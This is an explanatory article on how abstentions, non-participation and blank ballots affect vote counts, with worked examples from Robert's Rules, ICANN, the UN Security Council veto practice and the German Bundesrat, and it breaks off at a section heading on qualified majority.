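# Voting Options Beyond Yes and No: Abstention, Deferral and Undecided Ballots

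## How a third answer enters a count

A vote on a proposal usually has two possible outcomes, adoption or rejection, but voters often have more than two answers. They may decline to take a side, stay away, ask for more time, say that they do not know, or object that the question cannot be answered as worded. Parliaments, clubs, juries and referendums have to turn such answers into a result. So do internet standards bodies, prediction markets, and software that combines several AI models' answers to the same question.

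A few bodies try to do without a third answer. *Majorities with a Quorum* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2010), a comparison of voting rules in European parliaments, reports that the Norwegian parliament expects every member to attend and to vote for or against. A ban on abstention is hard to enforce. In *Oxymoron!*, an article for fellow experts on meeting procedure, Mezzera recalls members of bodies with such a ban who went to the restroom until the vote was over and were marked absent by the clerk. The standard mathematical model of a legislature, which dates from the 1940s, also leaves out a third answer and treats everything other than a yes as a no. *Anonymous Voting Rules with Abstention* (Zwicker, 2009) points out that an abstention or an absence in a real legislature often has an effect of its own.

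### Answers other than yes and no

A tenants' association is voting on whether to repaint the stairwell. One tenant, whose brother is the painter, attends and has the secretary record that she supports neither side. This is an *abstention*, a recorded choice to take part in a vote without supporting either side. Her neighbour is away on holiday, and another tenant refuses to come because he thinks the association is a waste of time. Both absences count as *non-participation*. If the association votes on paper, someone may also submit an empty slip. This *blank ballot* resembles an abstention, but nobody can tell whether the voter was undecided, protesting or unable to mark it.

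A tenant who answers "ask us again when we have a second quote" gives a *deferral*, an answer that asks for the decision to come later. If the association votes on a matter of fact, such as whether the old paint contains lead, a tenant who replies that she has no idea gives an *unsure answer*. A neighbour with a testing kit could still find out. If the question is whether the last painter finished on time, and the contract named no date, "there is no telling" is an *undecidable answer*. The question has no settled answer, so a better-informed voter would have to give the same reply.

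Ballots tend not to record these distinctions. Somebody who is unsure will often abstain, and the minutes will show the abstention but not the doubt. A referendum may not record even the abstention. The ballot usually has no box for it, as Eaves (2018) notes in *Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing*, and people then treat those who did not vote as having abstained.

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain name system, has a council that makes policy for generic domain names. The council's operating procedures do require a reason for every abstention, and they distinguish voluntary abstentions from obligatory ones (ICANN, 2026). A councillor may choose to abstain because, for instance, she feels inadequately informed or lacks the technical knowledge. She may be obliged to abstain if, for instance, she is a lawyer representing a client in a case related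 to the motion. ICANN discourages voluntary abstentions because councillors have a duty to inform themselves.

### Threshold, base, quorum and default outcome

The *threshold* is the number or share of yes votes that a proposal needs in order to pass, and a small error in stating it can change the result. A majority means more than half. Robert's Rules' *Frequently Asked Questions*, a digest of the American meeting manual *Robert's Rules of Order*, warns against the common definition "50 percent plus one". If 17 people vote, 9 yes votes are a majority, but they fall short of half plus one, which is 9½. Thresholds also can't be rounded down. Two thirds of 101 is 67.33, so 67 yes votes are not enough. A quick way to check for two thirds is to see whether the yes votes are at least double the no votes.

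A voting rule may require the yes votes to reach a given share of a total, called the *base*, which can be the votes for and against, the members present, or all members. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, calls the share the multiplier and the base the multiplicand, and observes that theorists usually compare rules by the multiplier alone. Practitioners overlook the base as well. The ICANN council once had percentage thresholds in its bylaws but no stated base. Someone asked "25% of what?" on an ICANN mailing list and then listed the same three possible bases. By September 2009, Doria (2009), in *Abstentions*, had narrowed the dispute to whether the default should be a majority of the members or a majority of the votes cast.

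The *quorum* is the minimum participation without which a vote has no effect. The *default outcome* is what happens if no option reaches its threshold, as in a tie, and it is usually that things stay as they are. Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, a tie on anything but an election leads to a second vote within 48 hours, and a second tie means rejection. The default can also favour the yes side. *Art. VIII. Vote*, from an older edition of Robert's manual, covers a member's appeal against a ruling by the chair. The question is whether the ruling shall stand, and on a tie it does, because only a majority can reverse it.

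### One vote under several rules

In an assembly of 100 members, 45 vote yes on a proposal, 40 vote no, 10 abstain and 5 are absent. Whether the proposal passes depends on the voting rule.

| The yes votes must | Base | Yes votes needed | Share reached | Result | A body with such a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exceed the no votes | 85 votes for and against | 43 | 52.9% | passes | Swedish parliament |
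| exceed half of those present | 95 members present | 48 | 47.4% | fails | Greek parliament, which also requires yes votes from a quarter of all members |
| exceed half of all members | 100 members | 51 | 45% | fails | Spanish Congress, for "organic" laws |
| reach two thirds of the votes for and against | 85 votes for and against | 57 | 52.9% | fails | UN General Assembly, on important questions |

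The parliamentary examples come from the economists Laruelle and Valenciano and describe the rules as of 2010. They also suggest another base, which they had not found in use anywhere, that includes absent members but leaves out abstainers, on the assumption that abstainers are indifferent. Here that base is 90, so the 45 yes votes are exactly half and the proposal fails by one vote.

The effect of the ten abstentions on the proposal also depends on the row. Where yes must exceed no, changing a no to an abstention improves the margin of yes over no by one vote, and changing it to a yes improves the margin by two. An abstention therefore falls halfway between a yes and a no, so it helps the proposal if the member would otherwise have voted no and hurts it if the member would otherwise have voted yes. Had all ten abstainers voted no, the proposal would have lost by 45 to 50. Moving from no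 to abstention matters most where a single no can defeat a proposal, as a permanent member's can on the UN Security Council.

If yes must exceed half of those present, abstaining has the same effect as voting no, because the abstainers enlarge the base without adding to the yes votes. If six of the ten had left the room instead, 89 members would have remained, and the proposal would have passed with the same 45 yes votes, since 45 is more than half of 89. If the base is all members, nobody can be neutral, because an abstention, an absence and a no all leave the yes side short of 51.

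Now suppose that yes only has to exceed no, but there is a quorum of 90. If the quorum counts only votes for and against, 85 is too few and the vote is void. If it counts all members present, 95 is enough and the proposal passes. Under the second rule, abstainers don't affect the comparison of yes with no, but they help make the result valid. Opponents who attend also help make it valid, which gives them a reason to stay away. If six of the 40 who voted no had stayed home, the vote would have been void. This tactic is well known from Italian referendums.

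An abstention cannot serve as a vote for delay in any of these counts. If the ten wanted more time, the tally would not show it. In most assemblies they would have to propose a delay as a separate motion, with its own yes-or-no vote, before the main vote. Robert's Rules includes a motion to postpone to a certain time, and a representative in the UN General Assembly may move to adjourn the debate. The names of such motions can mislead. Under Robert's Rules, a motion to "postpone indefinitely" gets rid of a proposal without a direct vote on it, and a motion to "lay on the table" is for setting business aside briefly when something urgent comes up. A third answer acts as a vote for delay only where the rules include "not now" among the answers to the main question and attach a consequence to it.

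### The common rule on abstentions

Many societies adopt *Robert's Rules of Order* for matters their bylaws don't cover. Under these rules, the effect of an abstention depends on the total used to calculate the required share. Ordinarily, a motion needs a majority or two thirds of the votes cast, so abstentions have no effect. If the bylaws require a share of the members present or of the entire membership, an abstention has the same effect as a no. *Robert's Rules* still doesn't consider it a vote, and calls the phrase "abstention votes" an oxymoron. The older *Art. VIII. Vote* says more loosely that a member who abstains might as well have voted with the winning side. The abstainer does allow that side to win, but the abstention isn't counted as a vote for it.

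People make consequential mistakes about this. Cagle's *Abstentions and Effect on Voting Questions*, a collection of a parliamentary adviser's replies to correspondents, describes a soccer club whose rules required two thirds of the membership present at the meeting. The vote was 42 yes, 21 no and 4 abstentions. Under the ordinary rule the motion would have passed, because 42 is exactly two thirds of the 63 who voted yes or no. Counting the four abstainers raised the base to 67 and the required votes to 45, so Cagle ruled that the motion had failed, even though the abstainers may have meant to stay neutral.

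The ordinary rule can also produce odd results. A university committee that wrote to Cagle had passed a motion by 5 to 0 with 8 abstentions, so the motion carried with the support of five people out of thirteen. The trustees of California State University worried about such results and changed the rule for tenure decisions, so that a candidate needs yes votes from more than half of all committee members. The change guards against a decision by a handful of members, but it makes every abstention count as a vote against the candidate.

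ICANN's council settled its own dispute the same way. The base is now the number of seats in each of the council's two houses, 7 and 13, regardless of how many councillors attend. Under ICANN's procedures, an abstention by default "functions as a 'No' vote". This is a problem for a lawyer whose professional code requires her to abstain and not to have her abstention count against the motion. ICANN keeps the base fixed and tries to replace the abstention with a vote. The group that appointed her may instruct her how to vote or send a substitute, or she may transfer her vote to another councillor.

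Blank ballots are treated like abstentions. *Art. VIII. Vote* calls them "simply waste paper", and tellers ignore them but include illegal votes in the base. In the article's example, 4 of 100 ballot papers are blank. Mr. A receives 37 votes, Mr. B receives 8, a man who may not hold the office receives 50, and one ballot is fraudulent. The base is 96, so an eligible candidate needs 49 votes, and nobody wins. If the 51 illegal ballots had been blank, the base would have been 45, and Mr. A's 37 votes would have been well above the 23 needed to win.

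A biologist who wrote to Cagle hoped to use this difference. By his account, his department's postal ballot came out at 11 for and 9 against, and three other voters had written "Abstain" because neither alternative was acceptable. He argued that these three had expressed an opinion and belonged in the base, which would raise it to 23 and defeat the proposal. Cagle disagreed, and the proposal passed by 11 to 9. On this view, a voter who rejects the question itself should act before the vote, by moving to amend the motion or send it to a committee. That advice is hard to follow in a postal ballot with no meeting beforehand, like the biologist's.

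### Present but silent

Members of the US House of Representatives once openly fought over whether abstainers count towards a quorum. For years, members who wanted to block business sat in the chamber and refused to vote, so that the votes cast fell short of a majority of the House. *Hinds' Precedents, Volume 4*, a compilation of rulings, records how the practice ended on 29 January 1890. That day, 161 members voted to take up a disputed West Virginia election and 2 voted against, but a quorum was 165 of the House's about 328 members. Speaker Thomas Reed told the clerk to write down the names of 41 members who were present and refusing to vote, and declared that there was a quorum.

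Reed argued mainly that the Constitution lets the House compel members to attend, and that this power would be worthless if members whom the House had brought in could still prevent a quorum by keeping quiet. He also pointed out that the House passed bills almost daily on totals below a quorum, because nobody objected, and that this made sense only if a quorum depended on presence. The arithmetic of the old practice also supports him, because silence could damage a proposal more than opposition. If just two of the silent members had voted no, the House would have had its 165 votes and the yes side would have won by 161 to 4.

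Most modern rules follow Reed in counting members who abstain toward the quorum. The UN General Assembly treats abstaining members as not voting, but it requires a majority of members to be present for any decision, so a delegation that is present and abstains still counts toward the quorum. Mezzera explains that in a roll call under Robert's manual, the clerk records members who answer "present" or "abstain" only to establish the quorum.

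### The pivotal voter

A *pivotal voter* is one whose ballot can change the outcome, given how the others voted. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe vote on a proposal that passes only if yes votes outnumber no votes. If Ana and Ben both vote yes, the proposal passes whatever Chloe does, so she is not pivotal. If Ana votes yes and Ben votes no, Chloe is pivotal. Her yes would pass the proposal and her no would defeat it. Her abstention would also defeat it, because a tie means rejection. If Ana votes yes and Ben abstains, Chloe is still pivotal, but her abstention would let the proposal pass by one vote to none, and only her no would defeat it.

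Under Robert's Rules, the chair of a large assembly should stay impartial and not vote, except in a secret ballot or when the chair's vote would affect the result. If the vote is tied, the chair may vote yes and carry the motion. If yes is ahead by one, the chair may vote no, and the resulting tie defeats the motion.

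## The UN Security Council: abstaining instead of vetoing

The UN Security Council is the only international body that can authorise the use of armed force. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members elected for two-year terms. A resolution on anything other than procedure passes if at least nine of the fifteen members vote yes and none of the permanent members *vetoes* it by voting no.

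An elected member's abstention has the same effect as a no vote, because a resolution needs a fixed number of yes votes. The same is true for every member of the German Bundesrat. A permanent member's abstention doesn't add to the nine yes votes required, but it doesn't veto the resolution either, so its effect depends on how the others vote. Suppose no other permanent member votes no. If nine others vote yes, the resolution passes whether the member abstains or votes yes. If only eight do, it fails whether the member abstains or votes no. In *Voting Power in the UN Security Council*, Felsenthal and Machover (2014) therefore call a permanent member's abstention a "tertium quid", a third thing that is neither a yes nor a no.

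### How abstaining stopped being a veto

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires nine yes votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which on a plain reading means that all five must vote yes. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, where delegates drafted the Charter, the future permanent members gave the impression that they read it this way. But according to Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, they were still arguing in private about voluntary abstentions, and some changed their minds.

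The first case came on 29 April 1946, in a debate about Spain. The Soviet representative said that his voting no would make adoption impossible, and abstained. The Council declared resolution 4 adopted. On 1 August 1947, Britain abstained on a resolution about Indonesia and asked the Council not to treat this as a veto. The Council's Syrian president replied that it was by then "jurisprudence in the Security Council" that an abstention is not a veto. He took the "concurring votes" to be those of the permanent members that take part in the vote, and no member challenged him.

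The practice soon became routine. The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official digest of the Council's early decisions, lists 64 apparently non-procedural decisions from 1946 to 1954 that passed with at least one permanent member abstaining. Some elected members doubted that this was legal. When the Council recommended Israel's admission to the UN in March 1949, by 9 votes to 1 with one permanent member abstaining, they objected that not all five permanent members had supported the resolution, and that the Council could not modify the Charter by establishing principles of its own. Their objection had some merit, because amending the Charter requires ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent ones. But all five had affirmed the new reading of the Charter, which took away their own power to block decisions by abstaining.

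In 1971 the International Court of Justice endorsed the practice of not treating a permanent member's abstention as a veto, in an advisory opinion on Namibia. The Court found that UN members had generally accepted the practice, and reasoned that a permanent member that wants to prevent a resolution "has only to cast a negative vote". Sievers and Daws regard this as definitive. Felsenthal and Machover still call the practice a "de facto interpretation", because no legally binding authority has made it, and they suggest that this may be why nobody has amended Article 27(3) to match.

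Under this practice, the Council can act even if no permanent member votes yes. This was impossible before 1965 because the Council had only six elected members and needed seven yes votes. It now has ten elected members and needs nine yes votes. On 15 December 1973, all ten voted for resolution 344, on a peace conference for the Middle East. France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States abstained, China did not take part, and the Council treated the resolution as adopted.

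### Two ways to lose a vote in 2026

On 11 March 2026, while Iran was at war with the United States and Israel, the Council voted on a Bahraini draft that condemned Iranian attacks on Jordan and the Gulf states. It passed as resolution 2817 with 13 votes in favour, while China and Russia abstained (Mishra, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*). Either country could have vetoed it. The Council then voted on a Russian draft that urged all parties to stop fighting and named none of them. Four members voted yes, two voted no and nine abstained. The draft was five yes votes short, so it would have failed even if nobody had voted no.

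On 7 April, China and Russia did veto another Bahraini draft, on protecting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), the official summary of the meeting, gives 11 votes in favour, 2 against (China and Russia) and 2 abstentions (Colombia and Pakistan). If China and Russia had abstained again, the draft would have passed by 11 to 0 with 4 abstentions. A resolution on aid crossings into Syria had passed by that tally in January 2020, with France as the only permanent member in favour. The abstentions by Colombia and Pakistan made no difference, because the draft would still have failed if both had voted yes, with 13 votes in favour.

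An American draft on monitoring sanctions against Iran failed on 17 September by the same vote of 11 to 2 with 2 abstentions (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). On 30 October the Council considered two drafts on Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco annexed in 1975. Russia vetoed the American one. A Russian draft to extend the UN peacekeeping mission there by a year then received 3 votes in favour, 1 against and 11 abstentions, so the United States did not need its veto (Lederer 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). Without an agreement, the default outcome was a large change, because the mission had been there for 35 years and its mandate was due to expire the next day.

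### Counting the patterns

Theorists call the standard yes-or-no model of a legislature a *simple voting game*. *Ternary Voting Games* (Machover and Felsenthal, 1997) added abstention as a third option. In a *ternary voting game*, the voting rule gives a result for every way of dividing the voters into yes, no and abstaining, and a voter who moves from no to abstaining, or from abstaining to yes, can never turn a pass into a failure. Modelling the Council requires this third option. A resolution passes if nine elected members vote yes and everyone else abstains, but it fails if one permanent member switches from abstaining to no. The yes votes are the same in both cases, so no formula based only on them can give both results, whatever weights it uses.

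The *Penrose measure*, which Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946, is the proportion of the other members' possible vote patterns in which a given member is pivotal. The *Banzhaf index* converts the members' counts of pivotal patterns into shares that add up to 1. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe need two yes votes to pass a proposal, Ana has a veto, and nobody may abstain. Ben and Chloe can vote in four ways, and Ana is pivotal in the three where at least one of them votes yes. Ben is pivotal in one of four, when Ana votes yes and Chloe votes no, and Chloe's position is the same. The Penrose measures are therefore 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, and the Banzhaf indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025), a study of power in the EU Council, describes this kind of power as potential influence over the outcome. Neither measure accounts for persuasion,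 threats or money.

In their 2014 paper, Felsenthal and Machover calculate the Council's figures both for the actual rule and for a strict reading of Article 27(3), under which abstaining counts as a veto. On the strict reading, fifteen members with two options each can vote in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways. A resolution passes in the 848 cases where all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes. Each permanent member is pivotal in all 848. An elected member is pivotal only in the 84 where it and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes.

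For the actual rule, the paper gives each permanent member three options and each elected member two, since an elected member's abstention works like a no. That makes 3⁵ × 2¹⁰ = 248,832 patterns. The paper adds up the patterns for the 27 combinations of yes votes and abstentions that let a resolution pass, and gets 9,949. A shorter calculation confirms this total. If no permanent member vetoes, each of the fifteen members either votes yes or doesn't, and at least nine must vote yes. The number of ways to pick nine or more members out of fifteen is 5,005 + 3,003 + 1,365 + 455 + 105 + 15 + 1 = 9,949.

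With three options, a member is pivotal if lowering its support by one step, from yes to abstaining or from abstaining to no, makes a passing draft resolution fail. An elected member is pivotal when exactly eight of the other fourteen members vote yes and nobody vetoes, with 3,003 possible combinations of yes voters. A permanent member is pivotal whenever at least eight others vote yes and nobody else vetoes, with 6,476 possible combinations. The permanent member must vote yes for the draft to pass if exactly eight others do, but can abstain if more than eight do.

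| | If abstaining were a veto | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vote patterns | 32,768 | 248,832 |
| Patterns that pass | 848 (2.6%) | 9,949 (4.0%) |
| Penrose measure, permanent member | 0.052 | 0.078 |
| Penrose measure, elected member | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Banzhaf index, permanent member | 0.167 | 0.104 |
| Banzhaf index, elected member | 0.017 | 0.048 |
| Passing patterns that one elected member could defeat | 9.9% | 30.2% |

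When permanent members may abstain without blocking a draft, each one's share of the power falls from 0.167 to 0.104. Each is pivotal more often by the Penrose measure, but elected members gain much more. If all five permanent members have to vote yes, a draft needs only four elected members, and most passing combinations include more than four. If permanent members may abstain, a draft needs one more elected member's vote for each abstention, and elected members are pivotal almost five times as often.

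### Are all patterns equally likely?

These percentages are probabilities only if every voting pattern is equally likely. That requires members to vote independently, with each elected member voting yes half the time and each permanent member voting yes, voting no and abstaining a third of the time each. Felsenthal and Machover themselves call the assumption of equal thirds "more debatable".

It also affects the comparison between 2.6% and 4.0%, which changes both the rule on abstention and how often a permanent member votes yes. A permanent member votes yes half the time in the strict version, but only a third of the time in the actual one. If permanent members abstained a third of the time and each abstention counted as a veto, only 848 of the 248,832 voting patterns would pass a draft, or 0.34%. Compared with that figure, the practice makes a random draft nearly twelve times as likely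 to pass, rather than about one and a half times as the published comparison suggests.

*Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* (2013) argues for treating yes and no as equally likely, because anyone can reword a proposal as its opposite, which swaps the two. It adds that this argument doesn't extend to abstention, which is rare in some legislatures and much more common in others. In *Equitable representation in councils*, Gould and Rablen (2016) model a Security Council in which each country first holds a national ballot, and abstains in the Council unless one side wins with the support of a third of eligible voters. The country then votes yes or no with probability 5/12 each and abstains with probability 1/6, rather than the 1/3 that equal probabilities would give. Under this model, a permanent member has 3.3 times the power of an elected one. The ratio is about 2 if all fifteen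 members choose among the three answers with equal probability, and about 10 if the model leaves out abstention.

The assumption that members vote independently is harder to defend as a description of the Council. China and Russia abstained together in March and vetoed together in April and September. Sponsors also negotiate drafts before a vote, so the 4.0% doesn't predict how often the Council will act. Gould and Rablen defend random voting on the grounds that it isolates what the rules give each member, regardless of current alliances. That is a reasonable use for the figures, but the ratio depends heavily on how often members abstain, which the rules alone don't determine.

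### A rule that scholars kept getting wrong

*Misreporting rules* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2001) found that studies of voting power widely described the rules of the Security Council and the US Congress as if an abstention were a no. A companion paper, *Models and reality* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2002), suggested that researchers misread the rules because the standard model has only yes and no votes, an example of what philosophers of science call theory-laden observation.

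*Misreporting rules* tested this idea on introductory textbooks on American government and international relations. These textbooks don't use the model, so it should not have misled their writers, but many of them also got the rules wrong. Felsenthal and Machover considered the result inconclusive, but they rejected another explanation, that abstention in these bodies is too rare and unimportant for writers to bother with. For the Council, the 64 early decisions on which a permanent member abstained support that rejection. The Charter may be a simpler explanation for the textbooks, since a writer who paraphrases Article 27(3) without looking up the practice will make this mistake, but it can't explain the same mistake about Congress.

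The mistake persists in Abe's *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026), which gives the Council's current rule as yes votes from all five permanent members and at least four others. Resolution 2817 would have failed under that rule. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) uses the same yes-or-no model but states that it ignores abstention "for the sake of simplicity".

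The simplification is convenient because it turns the veto into ordinary weighted voting, with 7 votes for each permanent member, 1 for each elected member and a threshold of 39. If each permanent member has x votes, four permanent members and all ten elected ones have 4x + 10, which must fall short of the threshold. Five permanent members and four elected ones have 5x + 4, which must reach it. So 4x + 10 must be less than 5x + 4, and x must be more than 6. The smallest whole number that works is 7, which makes the threshold 5 × 7 + 4 = 39.

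### Why a state abstains

The International Court of Justice endorsed the practice, reasoning that a member that abstains does not object to a proposal's approval. The member may still object to its content. In March 2026 China's ambassador said that his country shared the Gulf states' concerns but "had no choice but to abstain" because the text did not reflect the root cause of the conflict "in a balanced manner". In July, China and Russia abstained on resolution 2826, which extended the Secretary-General's monthly reports on attacks in the Red Sea by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement. Russia saw no added value in the resolution, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Secretary-General's Reporting Mandate on Houthi Attacks in Red Sea* (2026). China complained that the United States had attacked targets in Yemen after an earlier resolution in the series, which had not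 authorised force.

China made the same complaint about root causes in April and voted no. The April draft encouraged states to coordinate defensive efforts in the strait, including armed escorts for merchant ships. According to UNifeed's *UN / Strait of Hormuz Resolution* (2026), China's ambassador warned that such language was open to abuse, and Russia's called the draft "a blank check" for further aggression. Both governments seem to have tolerated one-sided condemnation but not a text that others could cite to justify military action.

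Sponsors know that an abstention is often the most they can get, and they write their drafts accordingly. Bahrain's April text had been watered down several times in the hope that Russia and China would abstain, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (2026). Abstaining also spares a permanent member the debate that the General Assembly must hold after every veto. After the April vote, a Russian diplomat had to defend the veto there, as the United Nations' *UN / Strait of Hormuz Veto* reports.

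Opponents of a weak draft can also avoid a veto, because any seven members can defeat a resolution by abstaining. In such a vote, an elected member that votes no states its position but does not change the result. Latvia voted against the Russian draft in March although it agreed with the principles in the text, because, its ambassador explained, Russia was violating them every day.

A member that only wants more time can ask for an adjournment. The Council has treated adjournment as procedural, so permanent members cannot veto it.

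### Present and not voting

Council members can also sit in the chamber and not respond when the president asks for votes in favour, votes against and abstentions. The Charter neither provides for this nor rules it out. It has the same effect as abstaining, so a permanent member can do it without blocking the resolution. *Algeria's non-participation in 2024 Western Sahara vote is first such case* (Sievers and Daws, 2024) counts nine instances between 1947 and 1971. The People's Republic of China then took over China's seat and did not participate in 73 votes in ten years, including most of those on peacekeeping.

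Some members have stayed out of a vote in protest, and some permanent members have done so to show firm opposition without using the veto. Others had a legal reason. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain decisions about settling it. A member that wasn't convinced the rule applied to it could stay out of the vote without conceding that it did. In 1990 Yemen's representative spoke of "sorrow and embarrassment" at having to deal with Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, a quarrel between two Arab countries, and did not vote.

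After 2001, no Council member chose non-participation until 31 October 2024, when Algeria did so in a vote on Western Sahara. Its representative complained about the content of the American draft and how the United States had run the negotiations. The resolution passed 12 to 0 with 2 abstentions, and Algeria did not participate in the next annual vote either. An abstention would have had the same effect on the count, but Sievers and Daws think that non-participation now attracts more attention because it is so rare.

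A permanent member's absence from a meeting doesn't block a resolution either. The Soviet Union boycotted the Council from January until August 1950 because the government that had lost the Chinese civil war still held China's seat. During the boycott, the Council adopted resolutions on the invasion of South Korea. The Soviet Union called them illegal because two permanent members had been missing, itself and the government it considered the rightful representative of China. Other members replied that the Council had long treated an absence like an abstention.

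The question of who represented China also led to a vote in which nobody took part. On 29 September 1950 the Council's British president ruled that inviting a delegate from Beijing was a procedural matter, so a veto could not stop it. The Chinese representative on the Council protested, and the president put the challenge to a vote. Nobody supported it, opposed it or abstained. The president concluded that his ruling stood, because no member had voted to overrule him.

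## The German Bundesrat and the EU Council: abstentions that count as no

Germany's sixteen state governments take part in federal lawmaking through a chamber called the Bundesrat. Some federal bills become law only if the Bundesrat consents. It can only object to the rest, and the Bundestag, the elected parliament, can override the objection. Every motion in the Bundesrat needs yes votes from more than half of the whole chamber.

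According to Birkmeier, Käufl and Pukelsheim's *Abstentions in the German Bundesrat and ternary decision rules* (2011), four states have 6 votes each in the Bundesrat, one has 5, seven have 4 and four have 3, for a total of 69. An ordinary motion therefore needs 35 yes votes, and a constitutional amendment needs two thirds, or 46. Because the base is always 69, an abstention has the effect of a no, a point also made in the Bundesrat's official guide, *Plenary Session Voting*.

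A state must also cast all its votes the same way. One member, the "vote caster", normally votes for the whole delegation, usually on the state cabinet's instructions. If another member from the same state votes differently, the state's entire vote is invalid. Because a motion needs a majority of all Bundesrat votes, an invalid vote has the same effect as a no.

The president of the Bundesrat generally counts only the hands raised in favour, so most votes leave no tally of noes and abstentions. The exceptions are roll calls, which the chamber holds on constitutional amendments and other very important decisions. Many states publish their own votes, but these lists don't always distinguish a no from an abstention. For a motion from Berlin in March 2025, the Rhineland-Palatinate government's *Tagesordnung der 1052. Sitzung des Bundesrates am 21. März 2025* (2025) records only "keine Zustimmung"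 (no consent), which could mean either.

### Coalitions that agree to abstain

States still abstain, mostly because their governing parties disagree. Most state governments are coalitions, and many include parties that are in opposition federally. When a federal bill divides the partners, they must still cast the state's votes as a single block. Birkmeier and colleagues explain that partners often settle this in advance with a clause in the coalition agreement that commits the state to abstain. The clause keeps a federal dispute outside the state government's control from breaking up the coalition.

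Bavaria used such a clause in late 2025, when the Bundesrat voted on whether to send a law on nursing care to the mediation committee, where members of both chambers look for a compromise. The Bavarian government's *Abstimmungsverhalten 1059. Sitzung* (2025) lists its vote as an abstention "gemäß Koalitionsvertrag", in accordance with the coalition agreement. The Bundesrat called the committee anyway. Nobody published a total, but under the majority rule at least 35 of the other states' 63 votes must have been yes. If the others had cast only 29 to 34 yes votes, Bavaria's abstention would have defeated a motion that its 6 votes could have carried.

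In this case the abstention worked in favour of the law, because the motion was to reopen it. Bavaria also abstained on a law on the use of health data in February 2024, according to the Bavarian government's *Abstimmungsverhalten BY 1041. BR-Sitzung am 02.02.2024* (2024), and that time the Bundesrat did not call the committee. When the motion is to consent to a bill, an abstention works against it.

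A clause that requires abstention therefore favors whichever coalition partner opposes the motion, because abstaining has the same effect as voting no. That partner is the bill's opponent in a vote on consent and the bill's supporter in a vote on mediation.

### A chamber of three states

Suppose a chamber has three states, a large one with 6 votes, a medium one with 4 and a small one with 3. A motion needs 7 of the 13 votes to pass. The large state supports a bill and the small one opposes it. The medium state has a coalition government of two equal partners who disagree, so it abstains.

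| Motion | Yes | No | Abstaining | More than half of all votes | More yes than no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to the bill | 6 | 3 | 4 | fails | passes |
| Send the bill to mediation | 3 | 6 | 4 | fails | fails |

If the majority is counted out of all 13 votes, both motions fail. A bill that needs consent then fails or at least stalls, while one that doesn't need it goes ahead unchanged. The states hold the same views in both cases, and the wording of the motion determines which side benefits from the abstention.

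If the medium state could split its votes between the partners, two for and two against, the motion to consent would pass by 8 to 5. If the state abstained and only yes and no votes counted, the motion would pass by 6 to 3, also a margin of three. Under the present rule, the abstention has the same effect as four no votes, although half of the state's government wanted to vote yes.

### What a neutral abstention would change

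Wolfgang Schäuble, Germany's interior minister from 2005 to 2009, proposed making abstentions neutral by measuring the one-half and two-thirds thresholds against the yes and no votes alone. He wanted to make stalemates in the Bundesrat rarer. Birkmeier and colleagues describe this as a change to the chamber's rules of procedure. But Article 52 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires an absolute majority, so the change would presumably take a constitutional amendment, which needs 46 votes in the Bundesrat.

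Their study uses a model of random voting to compare the two rules. Each state independently abstains with the same probability *t*, and votes yes or no with probability (1 − *t*)/2 each. They define a rule's *efficiency* as the share of random votes in which a motion passes, and track it as *t* rises from 0 to 1/3, which they consider close to the highest rate likely in practice.

In the chamber of three states, any two states have at least 7 votes, so a motion needs two yeses. If no state abstains, it passes in 4 of the 8 possible voting patterns. If each state votes yes, votes no or abstains with probability 1/3, there are 27 equally likely patterns, and the motion passes in 7 of them (26%) under the present rule. It would pass in 13 (48%) if yes votes only had to exceed no votes. That figure is just below half because the motion fails when all three states abstain.

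The same calculation for the sixteen real states gives these figures:

| Present rule, base of 69 | No abstentions | Each state abstains a third of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motion, 35 votes | 50% | 9% |
| Constitutional amendment, 46 votes | 11% | 0.5% |

Efficiency, the chance that a proposal passes, falls proportionally more for amendments than for ordinary motions. It drops to less than a twentieth of its previous level for amendments and to a little under a fifth for ordinary motions. Birkmeier and colleagues say that it falls a great deal for ordinary motions and only a little for amendments, which is right in percentage points.

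Under Schäuble's rule, the efficiency for ordinary motions stays near 50% at every rate of abstention, because yes and no remain equally likely to win and only ties are lost. For amendments it rises slightly, because chance alone produces a two-thirds majority more often when fewer votes are cast. The paper expresses doubt that frequent abstention should make the constitution easier to amend, and suggests that abstentions could be made neutral for ordinary motions only.

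The study also measures each state's power by its probability of being pivotal. As abstentions become more common, this probability falls for every state under the present rule, almost to zero for amendments. Under Schäuble's rule it rises somewhat. Each state's share of the total power hardly changes under either rule.

This last result doesn't hold for every chamber. In the chamber of three, any two states can pass a motion under the present rule, so all three have equal power. If a motion instead needs only more yes votes than no votes, and each answer has probability 1/3, the large state is pivotal in 7 of the 9 combinations of the other two states' answers, the medium state in 5 and the small one in 3.

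The result for the Bundesrat also depends on the assumption that all states abstain equally often, which the authors call "a bold hypothesis". They wanted to estimate separate rates but could not get enough data from the Bundesrat's archives. A state whose coalition matches the federal one has less reason to abstain than a state governed by one party from the federal government and one from the opposition, so the present rule probably reduces the influence of divided coalitions more. It is also doubtful that states abstain independently, because the same pair of parties may govern several states and disagree about the same bills in each.

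Higher efficiency would not necessarily help the federal government either, because the measure counts every motion that passes, including motions to send a bill to mediation. A more efficient chamber would consent to more bills, but it would also delay more of the others by sending them to mediation.

### Qualified majority and the Mercosur vote

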